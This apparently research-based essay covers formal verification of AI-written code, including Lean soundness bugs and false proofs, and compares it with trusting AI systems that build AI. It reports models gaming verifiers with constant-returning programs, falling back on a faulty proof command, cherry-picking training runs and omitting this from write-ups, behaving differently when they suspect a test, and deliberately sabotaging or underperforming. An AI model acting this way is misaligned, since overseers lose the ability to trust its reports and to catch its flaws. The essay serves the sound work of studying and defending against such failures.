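A proof would have exposed the circle mistake only if the specification had required the smallest circle. A sound checker guarantees that an accepted program meets its specification, even if an unreliable model wrote it. That guarantee means little if the specification allows wrong programs, and it fails if the checker accepts false proofs. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out, such as how long the program takes to run.

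### Specifications that wrong programs can meet

Suppose a team wants a routine that sorts sensor readings, but specifies only that the result must be in ascending order. A model could submit this Dafny program:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

Suppose the postcondition for a routine that sorts readings requires only that no element be larger than a later one. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because the list has no elements to compare, but it discards every reading. The team can add conditions, but most of the obvious ones leave another loophole. For example, if the output must also have the same length and the same distinct values as the input, the routine could still return [1, 1, 3] for [3, 1, 3], when the correct result is [1, 3, 3].

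| What the specification requires | A wrong result it still allows |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | [] |
| Also the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Also no values that are missing from the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| Also every value that appears in the input | [1, 1, 3] |
| Also each value as many times as in the input | None |

A faulty precondition can make a proof vacuous, or meaningless. If the routine required a list with fewer than zero elements, no input would be permitted and any code would pass. The mistake can go unnoticed unless the team also verifies the code that calls the routine, which requires proving that the calling code meets the precondition.

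Some wrong specifications look right even to a careful reader. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number *n* above 2 is the sum of two primes *p* and *q*. The misstated version in effect requires *p* + *q* − *n* to be zero. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 is zero, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the misstated theorem is true. A braking specification could contain the same error. If it used this subtraction to require that delivered pressure minus commanded pressure be zero, brakes that delivered no pressure would always meet it.

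A plain-language requirement may also omit a limit that the proof needs. AI Engineer describes a version of the zlib compression library that AI converted to Lean, with a proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The theorem holds only for inputs smaller than 1 GiB. That limit isn't in the requirement, so somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. The requirement is also weak, because a compressor that left every file unchanged would satisfy it.

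### Specifications written by models

When a model writes the specification as well as the code, "a verified program certifies whatever the model chose to state", as *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) puts it. The team then has to check the specification against the original requirement, as it would any other output of an unqualified tool.

Models can write specifications well for small, clearly described problems. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) tested a specification generator called LeetProof on 188 problems from a published benchmark, and its specifications matched the intended meaning in 97.4% of cases. The benchmark's own reference specifications were less reliable, with defects in 16 of the 188 (8.5%). But at a 2.6% error rate, a project of 10,000 functions would still have about 260 with proofs of the wrong property.

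Faulty reference specifications make a benchmark's other results hard to interpret. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited a Lean benchmark that accepts a model's specification if the model can prove it equivalent to the reference, and found flaws in 81 of the 161 entries. Models proved seven equivalences on flawed entries. In three, the model had made the same mistake as the reference, and in two it had reused a faulty helper function. The other two were vacuous, because on some input no program could satisfy either specification, and any two impossible specifications are equivalent. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports cruder defects in its own collection, such as placeholder values in 36 of 677 Dafny entries.

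Benchmarks that test code and specifications together find failures that a prover alone would miss. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) has models write code and specifications for 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. It checks whether the prover accepts the code and whether the specification covers the requirements, and it identifies poor specifications as a bottleneck. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites research in which specifications that Dafny's verifier had accepted were often wrong. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) calls the difference between a well-formed specification and what the user meant the "intent gap", though it tested only one model on two sets of Lean problems.

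There is less evidence on industrial requirements. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) describes a language-processing tool that correctly formalised 71% of 222 automotive requirements at Bosch. The survey also found that models wrote single assertions, which concern one point in a program, more reliably than complete contracts for a function. The systems surveyed are old, and current models should do better at both.

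Better models will still have to deal with ambiguous English. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text. The theorem covers all possible texts, so it doesn't predict how often a model will misread a short braking requirement. An engineer can ask whoever wrote the requirement what it means, and a model could be told to do the same.

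A team can test a specification before using it. *VeriContest* (2026) does this for each of its programming problems. It proves that a known-correct program satisfies the specification, to show that the specification isn't too strict, and checks that the specification rejects wrong outputs, to show that it isn't too weak. At least two experts also review each problem. For the sorting routine, testers could check that the specification rejects [] and [1, 1, 3] as outputs for the input [3, 1, 3]. According to *AfterVibe*, the benchmark *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) found that running specifications on examples caught errors that a language model acting as judge missed. But such tests reveal only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to include.

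### False proofs that a checker accepts

Proof checkers are programs and have bugs too. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a soundness bug as a flaw in the kernel that allows someone to prove a false statement. One such flaw is enough to make every statement provable, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. AI had helped to produce it, and it contained no gaps that Lean could detect. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that Lean's kernel failed to check an argument hidden inside a nested data type. The proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, because a week-old copy of nanoda had an unrelated bug in the place the proof needed.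 Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the flaw. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the bug deliberately, as part of a company launch, so this was not a model cheating on its own initiative.

OpenAI's models then found three more ways to prove a contradiction in Lean, and Lean's developers fixed them in August and September. The release notes from Lean (2026) describe them and how other checkers responded.

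| Flaw in Lean | Did nanoda accept a false proof too? |
|---|---|
| An argument in a nested data type escaped checking (the Collatz case) | An outdated version did, through a different bug |
| The answer to whether two expressions were equal depended on earlier questions | No |
| A malformed expression slipped past a test for whether it was a proposition | Yes |
| A 32-bit counter overflowed and corrupted the checker's memory | No |

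Experts disagree about how much a second checker helps. Just after the Collatz case, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no soundness error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel and then failed an independent checker. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean puts too much into its kernel. Later results weaken his point about independent checkers, because nanoda rejected the false proofs based on two of the three new flaws. But the shared failure in the table shows that two checkers can make the same mistake, as two programmers or two language models can.

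Other faulty proofs pass because the kernel never fully checks them. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code, which means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how Trail of Bits, while using GPT-5.6 for code review, found a fault in a low-level text-handling function and exploited it to get a nonsensical proof marked as correct. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that in Lean versions before 4.20, the command for suggesting a proof step could also report success without sending a finished proof to the kernel.

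At least one model trained to write proofs has produced a proof that relied on that older bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) examined an accepted answer by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B to a competition problem. The answer looked like a normal proof by induction, but in the hard step it tried several methods and then fell back on the faulty command. An audit of the proof's assumptions exposed the problem. The model may have found the command by trial and error, but either way the checker had accepted an unproved theorem.

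Translating code into logic, the weak point in FORGE, has caused errors in other program verifiers too. *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers* (2026) lists documented bugs in three of them. VerCors once treated the integer types int and short as identical, although they have different sizes, and Nagini failed to carry changes to shared data through to later steps. A small proof kernel cannot catch such errors, because it checks only the translated problem.

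*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes an error in Sundance, a new solver for program verification. A script can introduce temporary assumptions and withdraw them later, but Sundance ignored the withdrawals. It found a contradiction among assumptions that no longer applied, and a formally verified checker accepted the resulting proof. The proof was valid, but for a different problem from the one in the script. The same project found that lrat-trim, an unverified proof checker, accepted a "proof" that a satisfiable formula had no solution. The project's verified checkers rejected every such proof. Verifying the checker therefore removes one kind of error, but the translation of the script into the problem being proved still needs to be examined.

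Several defences take little effort. Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which rejects proofs that depend on assumptions the team hasn't approved. It also compares the proved statement with a trusted copy, so that a model can't substitute an easier one unnoticed. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026), a post to a system safety mailing list, warned about this kind of substitution. Comparator works from an exported file that contains no executable code, and its online version now runs nanoda by default. Lean's developers say it did not stop the Collatz exploit because the flaw was in the kernel that comparator relies on.

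### Timing, memory and the physical world

Even with a correct specification and a sound checker, a proof leaves out much of what makes equipment safe. The sorting specification doesn't limit how long the routine takes. If a control loop runs every 10 milliseconds and sorting takes 12, the right answer arrives too late. Dafny's integers and lists can also be arbitrarily large, so the proof doesn't show that the program will fit in a controller's memory.

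Provers can establish some of these properties. *Keel* includes proofs that its certificate checker's running time and memory use stay within linear limits, and Wei and colleagues used a notation in which time passes in discrete steps. Neither kind of proof gives the worst-case running time in milliseconds on a particular processor, which also depends on the processor's memory caches and on interruptions by other tasks.

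Code that is correct on its own can fail when several tasks run at once. Suppose two tasks record faults in a shared counter that stands at 5. Both read 5, both add one and both write 6, although the count should be 7. Each task's code still meets its specification, which is to write one more than the value it read. The proof for the xv6 operating system covers concurrent execution, but it needed a logic designed for that purpose.

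A proof about source code does not cover compiler errors, while a proof about compiled code depends on the accuracy of its processor model. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports that the xv6 project found 11 bugs in the kernel, including some that would crash it. The project also found a bug in the processor model and another in the program that translates the model into Lean. If such a bug remained, the proof might describe a processor that behaves differently from the real one.

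No proof about Add_Trim can show that the elevator moves the right way. If a technician connects the actuator backwards, a correct command pushes the aircraft's nose down instead of up. Similarly, a proof that braking software rejects readings above 200 bar doesn't show that 200 is the right limit. Engineers have to establish these facts through hazard analysis and tests on the real equipment.

Customers can also find it hard to tell which code a proof covers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from a company known for formal verification. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Both statements can be true if the vulnerabilities were in parts the proofs don't cover, but a data leak harms the user either way. On a certified project, the verification plan would have to state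 which functions the proofs cover and how the team checks the rest.

### When the generator matters again

Supporters of proof reply that human-written code has all these gaps too, since a specification can be wrong or a processor can malfunction whoever wrote the program. They add that a short specification is easier to review than a long program, and that the realistic alternative is often no verification. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, points to a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000, and complains that nobody is formally verifying such software.

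The reply is convincing for functions like Add_Trim or the sorting routine, where two or three conditions define the right result however long the code is. It is less convincing for certified projects as a group, where the alternative to a proof is a full set of reviews and tests, and many requirements have no short formal version.

Some specifications are long. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The post also reports that OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code, and that in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could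 easily have assumed so. The libsignal proof presents the same difficulty for software, because it relies on 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. Short conditions can also be hard to judge. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study recognised only about half of the incorrect postconditions they saw.

The comparison with human programmers also leaves out the programmer's intent. An engineer who writes a sorting routine wants it to sort, so they will almost certainly write a working one even if the specification doesn't rule out returning an empty list for every input. A model that has learned to get programs accepted lacks this safeguard unless its training also taught it to follow the user's intent.

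A program can pass verification without solving the intended task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) rewarded a model whenever a verifier accepted its program. On tasks with weak postconditions, the model earned full reward for programs that returned a constant. On others, it called a helper function that already contained the answer. *SpecRL* (2026) trained models to write specifications and had to give zero reward for conditions such as "true", because an empty specification that passes could otherwise score higher than a meaningful one that fails.

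Repeated attempts alone increase the risk that the checker will accept a wrong program. Suppose one attempt in a million produces a wrong program that passes. A team that submits 1,000 attempts has about a 0.1% chance of getting at least one such program, while a system that makes a million attempts has a 63% chance. This assumes that the attempts are random. A model that learns from each rejection may produce a wrong program that passes much sooner.

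Soundness bugs become more important for the same reason. According to Lean, the three flaws that OpenAI's models found appear only with deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source but not for developers checking their own ordinary code. When a team qualifies only the checker, its language model is an untrusted source, so these flaws matter there.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between its authors, Max and Thomas, over whether a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention within a year. Max expects this to happen because training against a checker rewards models for defeating it. Thomas also expects models to cheat, but thinks experts will catch them quickly. An exploit that the kernel accepts usually looks odd when examined another way. For example, writing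 out the malformed data type in the Collatz proof as ordinary source code produces an error at once.

Penalizing models for cheating during training may not stop them from cheating. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* cites evidence that punishing visible cheating can teach models to hide it. The paper's system therefore audits the finished program and proof instead of the model's reasoning, and the audit's result can override the verifier's.

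A team that wants certification credit for a checker of AI-written proofs would have to adapt how it qualifies the tool. Conventional qualification tests show that a tool works in its intended use by engineers who want correct results. This checker also needs tests with deliberately false proofs, including published exploits. The team would also need to handle the list of known bugs more carefully, because a model may use a banned faulty feature if no program enforces the ban.

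A qualified checker is supposed to stay the same throughout a project, but de Moura advises anyone who relies on independent checkers to keep them all up to date. A team that froze its checker in June 2026 would by September have been using a version with several published ways to prove any statement, including false ones. The team would have to requalify the checker after each soundness fix, or show that none of its accepted proofs used the flaw, for example by rechecking them all with the corrected version.

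## The parallel with trusting AI systems that build AI

AI companies use language models to build new language models. A model may write the code that trains its successor, design the experiments that determine how to train it, or help judge whether it is safe to release. In each case the model is a development or verification tool, and its errors can end up in the next system. Car makers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 have to consider how far they can trust the tools that build a vehicle's AI, but a company that trains a general-purpose model has no comparable standard to meet.

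### The tool questions in an AI laboratory

An assessor would ask whether the model can insert an error or miss one, and whether anyone would notice, and the answers depend on what the model is used for.

| What the model does | Example of an error | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Writes training code | A filter discards all documents in one language | Tests of the filter, or poor results in that language |
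| Writes training examples | Some examples teach the successor to report success when a task has failed | Reading a sample, or testing the successor's honesty |
| Designs and reports experiments | A fault in the setup looks like a discovery | Another team repeating the experiment |
| Grades answers during training | Convincing wrong answers get high marks | Comparing the marks with those of experts |
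| Tests the finished successor | A dangerous behaviour goes unreported | Possibly nothing before release |

Training adjusts the successor to produce whatever the grader marks highly, so the grader's mistakes become part of the product. In aviation terms, the grader would therefore meet criterion 1, like a code generator, even though it looks like a verification tool, which could only miss errors.

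Validas grades tools that evaluate a car's AI more strictly than tools that train it. By the same reasoning, the last row of the table is the most important one for an AI company. It is also where the company has the least basis for judgment, because testers can tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian but have no agreed way to determine whether a general model is safe.

### How much of the work AI already does

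Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

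The 88% figure measures human involvement, not independent verification, because the engineer who steers an agent can't also be its independent reviewer. The other 12% of changes may still have been checked afterwards by a reviewer or an automatic test.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit. In an interview quoted in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's progress. The two accounts may be compatible, because the October report looked for a change in the overall rate of progress, and AI could do a large share of the work without changing that rate.

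AI systems are also taking over the checking of code. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most people Clark meets at leading laboratories now code entirely through AI systems and increasingly use them to write tests and check the code. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes agents that verify code and merge it into a company's software, either with a person reviewing each step or nearly on their own. When the same model writes the code and the tests, a common-cause error can affect both, so that the tests fail to catch it.

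Faster models also leave reviewers with more to check. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. If checking such a result takes two hours, its share of the total effort rises from 20% to 31%. Keeping the share at 20% would require cutting checking to 1.1 hours.

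### Misleading results from AI researchers

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether models could invent a training method on their own. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and they had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which neither model had seen. SDPO is a human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

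Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch accounted for the method's slower training and excluded illegitimate gains. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good because scores vary by chance. If those scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Transcripts showed that both models had recognised this problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented known ideas as new. Epoch's researchers had to check every result, which used up some of the time the models were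 supposed to save.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper during training did better but still did not match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it.

An unintentional error can mislead just as badly. Another Epoch study, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), gave models tasks from the group's daily work. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The best two models met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. Epoch did hand over one task, making basic charts, after Fable 5.1 produced acceptable ones on the first try most of the time. That resembles qualifying a tool for a narrow use, except that a person can see at once whether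 a chart is wrong.

The study's November round included newer models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with this preference would be a poor grader for its successor, because training would reward answers that resemble the grader's own over better ones. The code review experiments found less bias where a program could verify the result, so the danger is probably greatest in tasks that depend on judgement.

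### Which research results somebody can check

Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks that contribute to AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. For tool qualification, how easily someone can check the result matters more than how far the task is automated.

| Research task | Available check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Make training code faster | Time it, and compare the trained models | Small numerical differences that matter only in a much longer run |
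| Correct a data filter | Run it on documents that people have labelled | Kinds of document missing from the sample |
| Raise a benchmark score | Have a fixed program score fresh runs on new questions | Answers that satisfy the scoring program but not the intended task |
| Invent a training method | Repeat the training with other models and random seeds | Failure at a scale too expensive to test |
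| Explain why a model behaves as it does | Use the explanation to predict the effect of a change | A different explanation that makes the same predictions |
| Argue that a future model will be safe | Expert criticism | An error that the experts share |

A conventional program could have prevented the inflated scores in Epoch's test by counting the runs and rescoring the final method on new runs. The rows towards the bottom of the table depend more on people's judgement. No program could have distinguished GPT-6 Astra's setup fault from a real finding without information about the experiment's purpose.

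Most evidence of AI's research ability comes from the upper rows. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks show agents making progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but AI research also includes much work where it isn't. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers were not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

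Even the measurable part is getting harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this difficulty at METR, which largely does this kind of testing, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A company that wanted to qualify a model for research would need tests beyond the model's current abilities, and would have to replace them as models improved.

### Errors that pass from one model to the next

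Programmers have worried for decades about tools that build their own successors. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described in 1984 how someone could alter a C compiler so that it added a secret password to the login program. The altered compiler would also recognise its own source code and add both alterations to each new version of itself. The attacker could then remove the alterations from the compiler's source code, and a reviewer who read every line would find nothing.

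David A. Wheeler later developed a way to detect this with a second, independent compiler. Engineers use the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is deterministic and nobody has tampered with it, the final executable matches the suspect compiler's executable bit for bit.

An AI company has no such comparison. If two models each wrote training examples for a successor, the two successors would have different parameters even if both sets of examples were good, so a mismatch would not show that either set was bad.

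Reading the training examples may not help either. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists containing only numbers. A second model trained on those lists named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. The effect did not appear when the two models had different base models. An AI company that has one model write training data for another from the same family could therefore pass on a trait that no reviewer would find in the data.

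Training a model on faulty code can also change its behaviour outside programming. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. Unlike a compiler bug, a fault in training data may change behaviour that nobody would think to test for.

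Errors can also accumulate across generations of models. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that escapes every test and passes to all later models. After ten generations, the current model has about a 40% chance of containing at least one such flaw. The true figure could be much lower, because real flaws may disappear in retraining or be found in use, but qualifying only the latest model would not reveal the flaws it had inherited.

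### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Qualifying only the checker would avoid most of these problems if there were a sound checker for safe models. It would need a specification of safety covering everything the model might be asked to do and a method for proving that a model with billions of parameters satisfies it, and neither exists. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but each network had only 300 neurons, and the properties concerned a few numerical inputs such as the distance to the other aircraft.

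*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for quantitative safety guarantees with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. People can check the proof with a conventional proof checker. The verifier can also examine each action the AI proposes instead of the AI's parameters. The AI then doesn't need to be trusted, just as the code generator doesn't in a project that relies on SPARK.

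Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns a model of the world, not the world itself. Engineers cannot guarantee that an AI's advice will harm nobody, because they lack both the theory and the measurements needed to predict how people and living cells would respond to it. The proof about Add_Trim has the same limit on a smaller scale.

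Dalrymple and colleagues don't require an exact world model. It can instead allow for uncertainty by covering a range of possibilities wide enough to include the truth. This makes a guarantee more credible but can also make it useless. Suppose an AI controls the gap between two cars, and the world model must cover every road surface. A car travelling at speed *v* on a road with friction coefficient *μ* needs a braking distance of

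> *d* = *v*² / (2*μg*)

where *g* is 9.81 m/s². At 20 m/s this is about 25 metres on a dry road with *μ* = 0.8, but about 204 metres on ice with *μ* = 0.1. A verifier that had to assume ice everywhere would reject almost any gap that drivers keep in practice. Engineers could add a sensor for ice, but then the proof would depend on the sensor.

The approach is most promising where engineers already have good mathematical models, as with electricity grids or control software. It offers much less for a chatbot or an AI that does research, because nobody can write down all the acceptable effects of a conversation or a scientific paper. AI could help to write the world model and the specification, but people would have to check both for gaps that let wrong programs pass.

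### Models that recognise tests

Without a proof, a company has to rely on tests. The calculation for the range-check model assumed that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. That assumption failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars. Their engine software detected laboratory tests and cut emissions during them, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

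The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. There is some evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, though a model that considers the possibility may still behave as usual. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and a model that is told about a test may react differently from one that only suspects it.

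If recognising a test does change a model's behaviour, more tests of the same kind won't help much. Suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of the tasks it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 96% of test cases but never in real use. In 2,995 test cases, testers would see about six instances of misbehaviour on average, a rate of 0.2%, while the rate in real use would be 25 times higher.

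A narrow reviewer could have this problem without any tendency to deceive. If engineers delete range checks to create the trial functions, and the results look like exercises, the model may search them harder than ordinary files. The team could mix planted faults into real work and compare the miss rate there with the rate in the trials. Full verification is less affected because it doesn't depend on predicting how the model will behave.

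peralice's work also shows how easily a reviewer can be misled. Graders had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, and peralice at first took these for false alarms because of the model's own account of what it had done. A closer look showed that the numbers in that account differed from those in the code.

### Automating alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. AI companies would like models to do much of this research. The question of whether a tool can be trusted then becomes circular, because the tool's output is the evidence that later tools are safe.

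The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) that trying to automate this research is important and has a real chance of success, but could fail in many ways. If AI speeds up making models more capable, human safety researchers may be unable to keep up without similar help. Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, such as experiments on how to detect dishonesty, from conceptual research, such as arguments about whether a method will still work on far more capable systems. Because people have more practice evaluating experiments, he sees hope in automating the empirical work first and using its results to make AI more trustworthy for the conceptual work. Researchers could evaluate the output, or study the model that produced it to learn whether it was trying to do the task.

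John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, doubts that people would recognise bad work by AI systems. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth argues that early AI systems used for research are more likely to cause disaster by producing plausible but wrong solutions to the harder problem of aligning later systems than by plotting against their developers. A company might then train a much more powerful model, believing it had solved the problem. The aviation rule that a tool must give at least as much confidence as the process it replaces is little help, because human researchers have never aligned such a system, so no human success rate exists for comparison.

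The Epoch experiment supports parts of both arguments. The models exaggerated, as Wentworth would expect, even on a task with a measurable result. But people caught the exaggeration because they had the transcripts, a strong baseline and a human result for comparison. Conceptual research offers no such baseline, although people could still read the transcripts.

Conventional tool qualification also assumes that a tool has no aims of its own, and deliberate sabotage would break that assumption. In *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT*, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2025) instructed AI agents to sabotage machine-learning projects or to perform below their ability. Other models monitoring the agents were good at detecting sabotaged code but worse at detecting deliberate underperformance. A safety researcher would face the same difficulty with a model that ran every experiment correctly but deliberately avoided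 proposing the most useful one.

These arguments lead to different decisions about how much human checking to keep. Anthropic, which is itself automating research, writes in *When AI builds itself* that securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems will matter much more if they can fully build their successors. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that companies have major incentives to take people out of the process, because the first to automate research could gain a decisive advantage. In a joint statement that Import AI reproduces, chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A slower pace would give people more time to repeat experiments and read transcripts before one model's results are used in the next.
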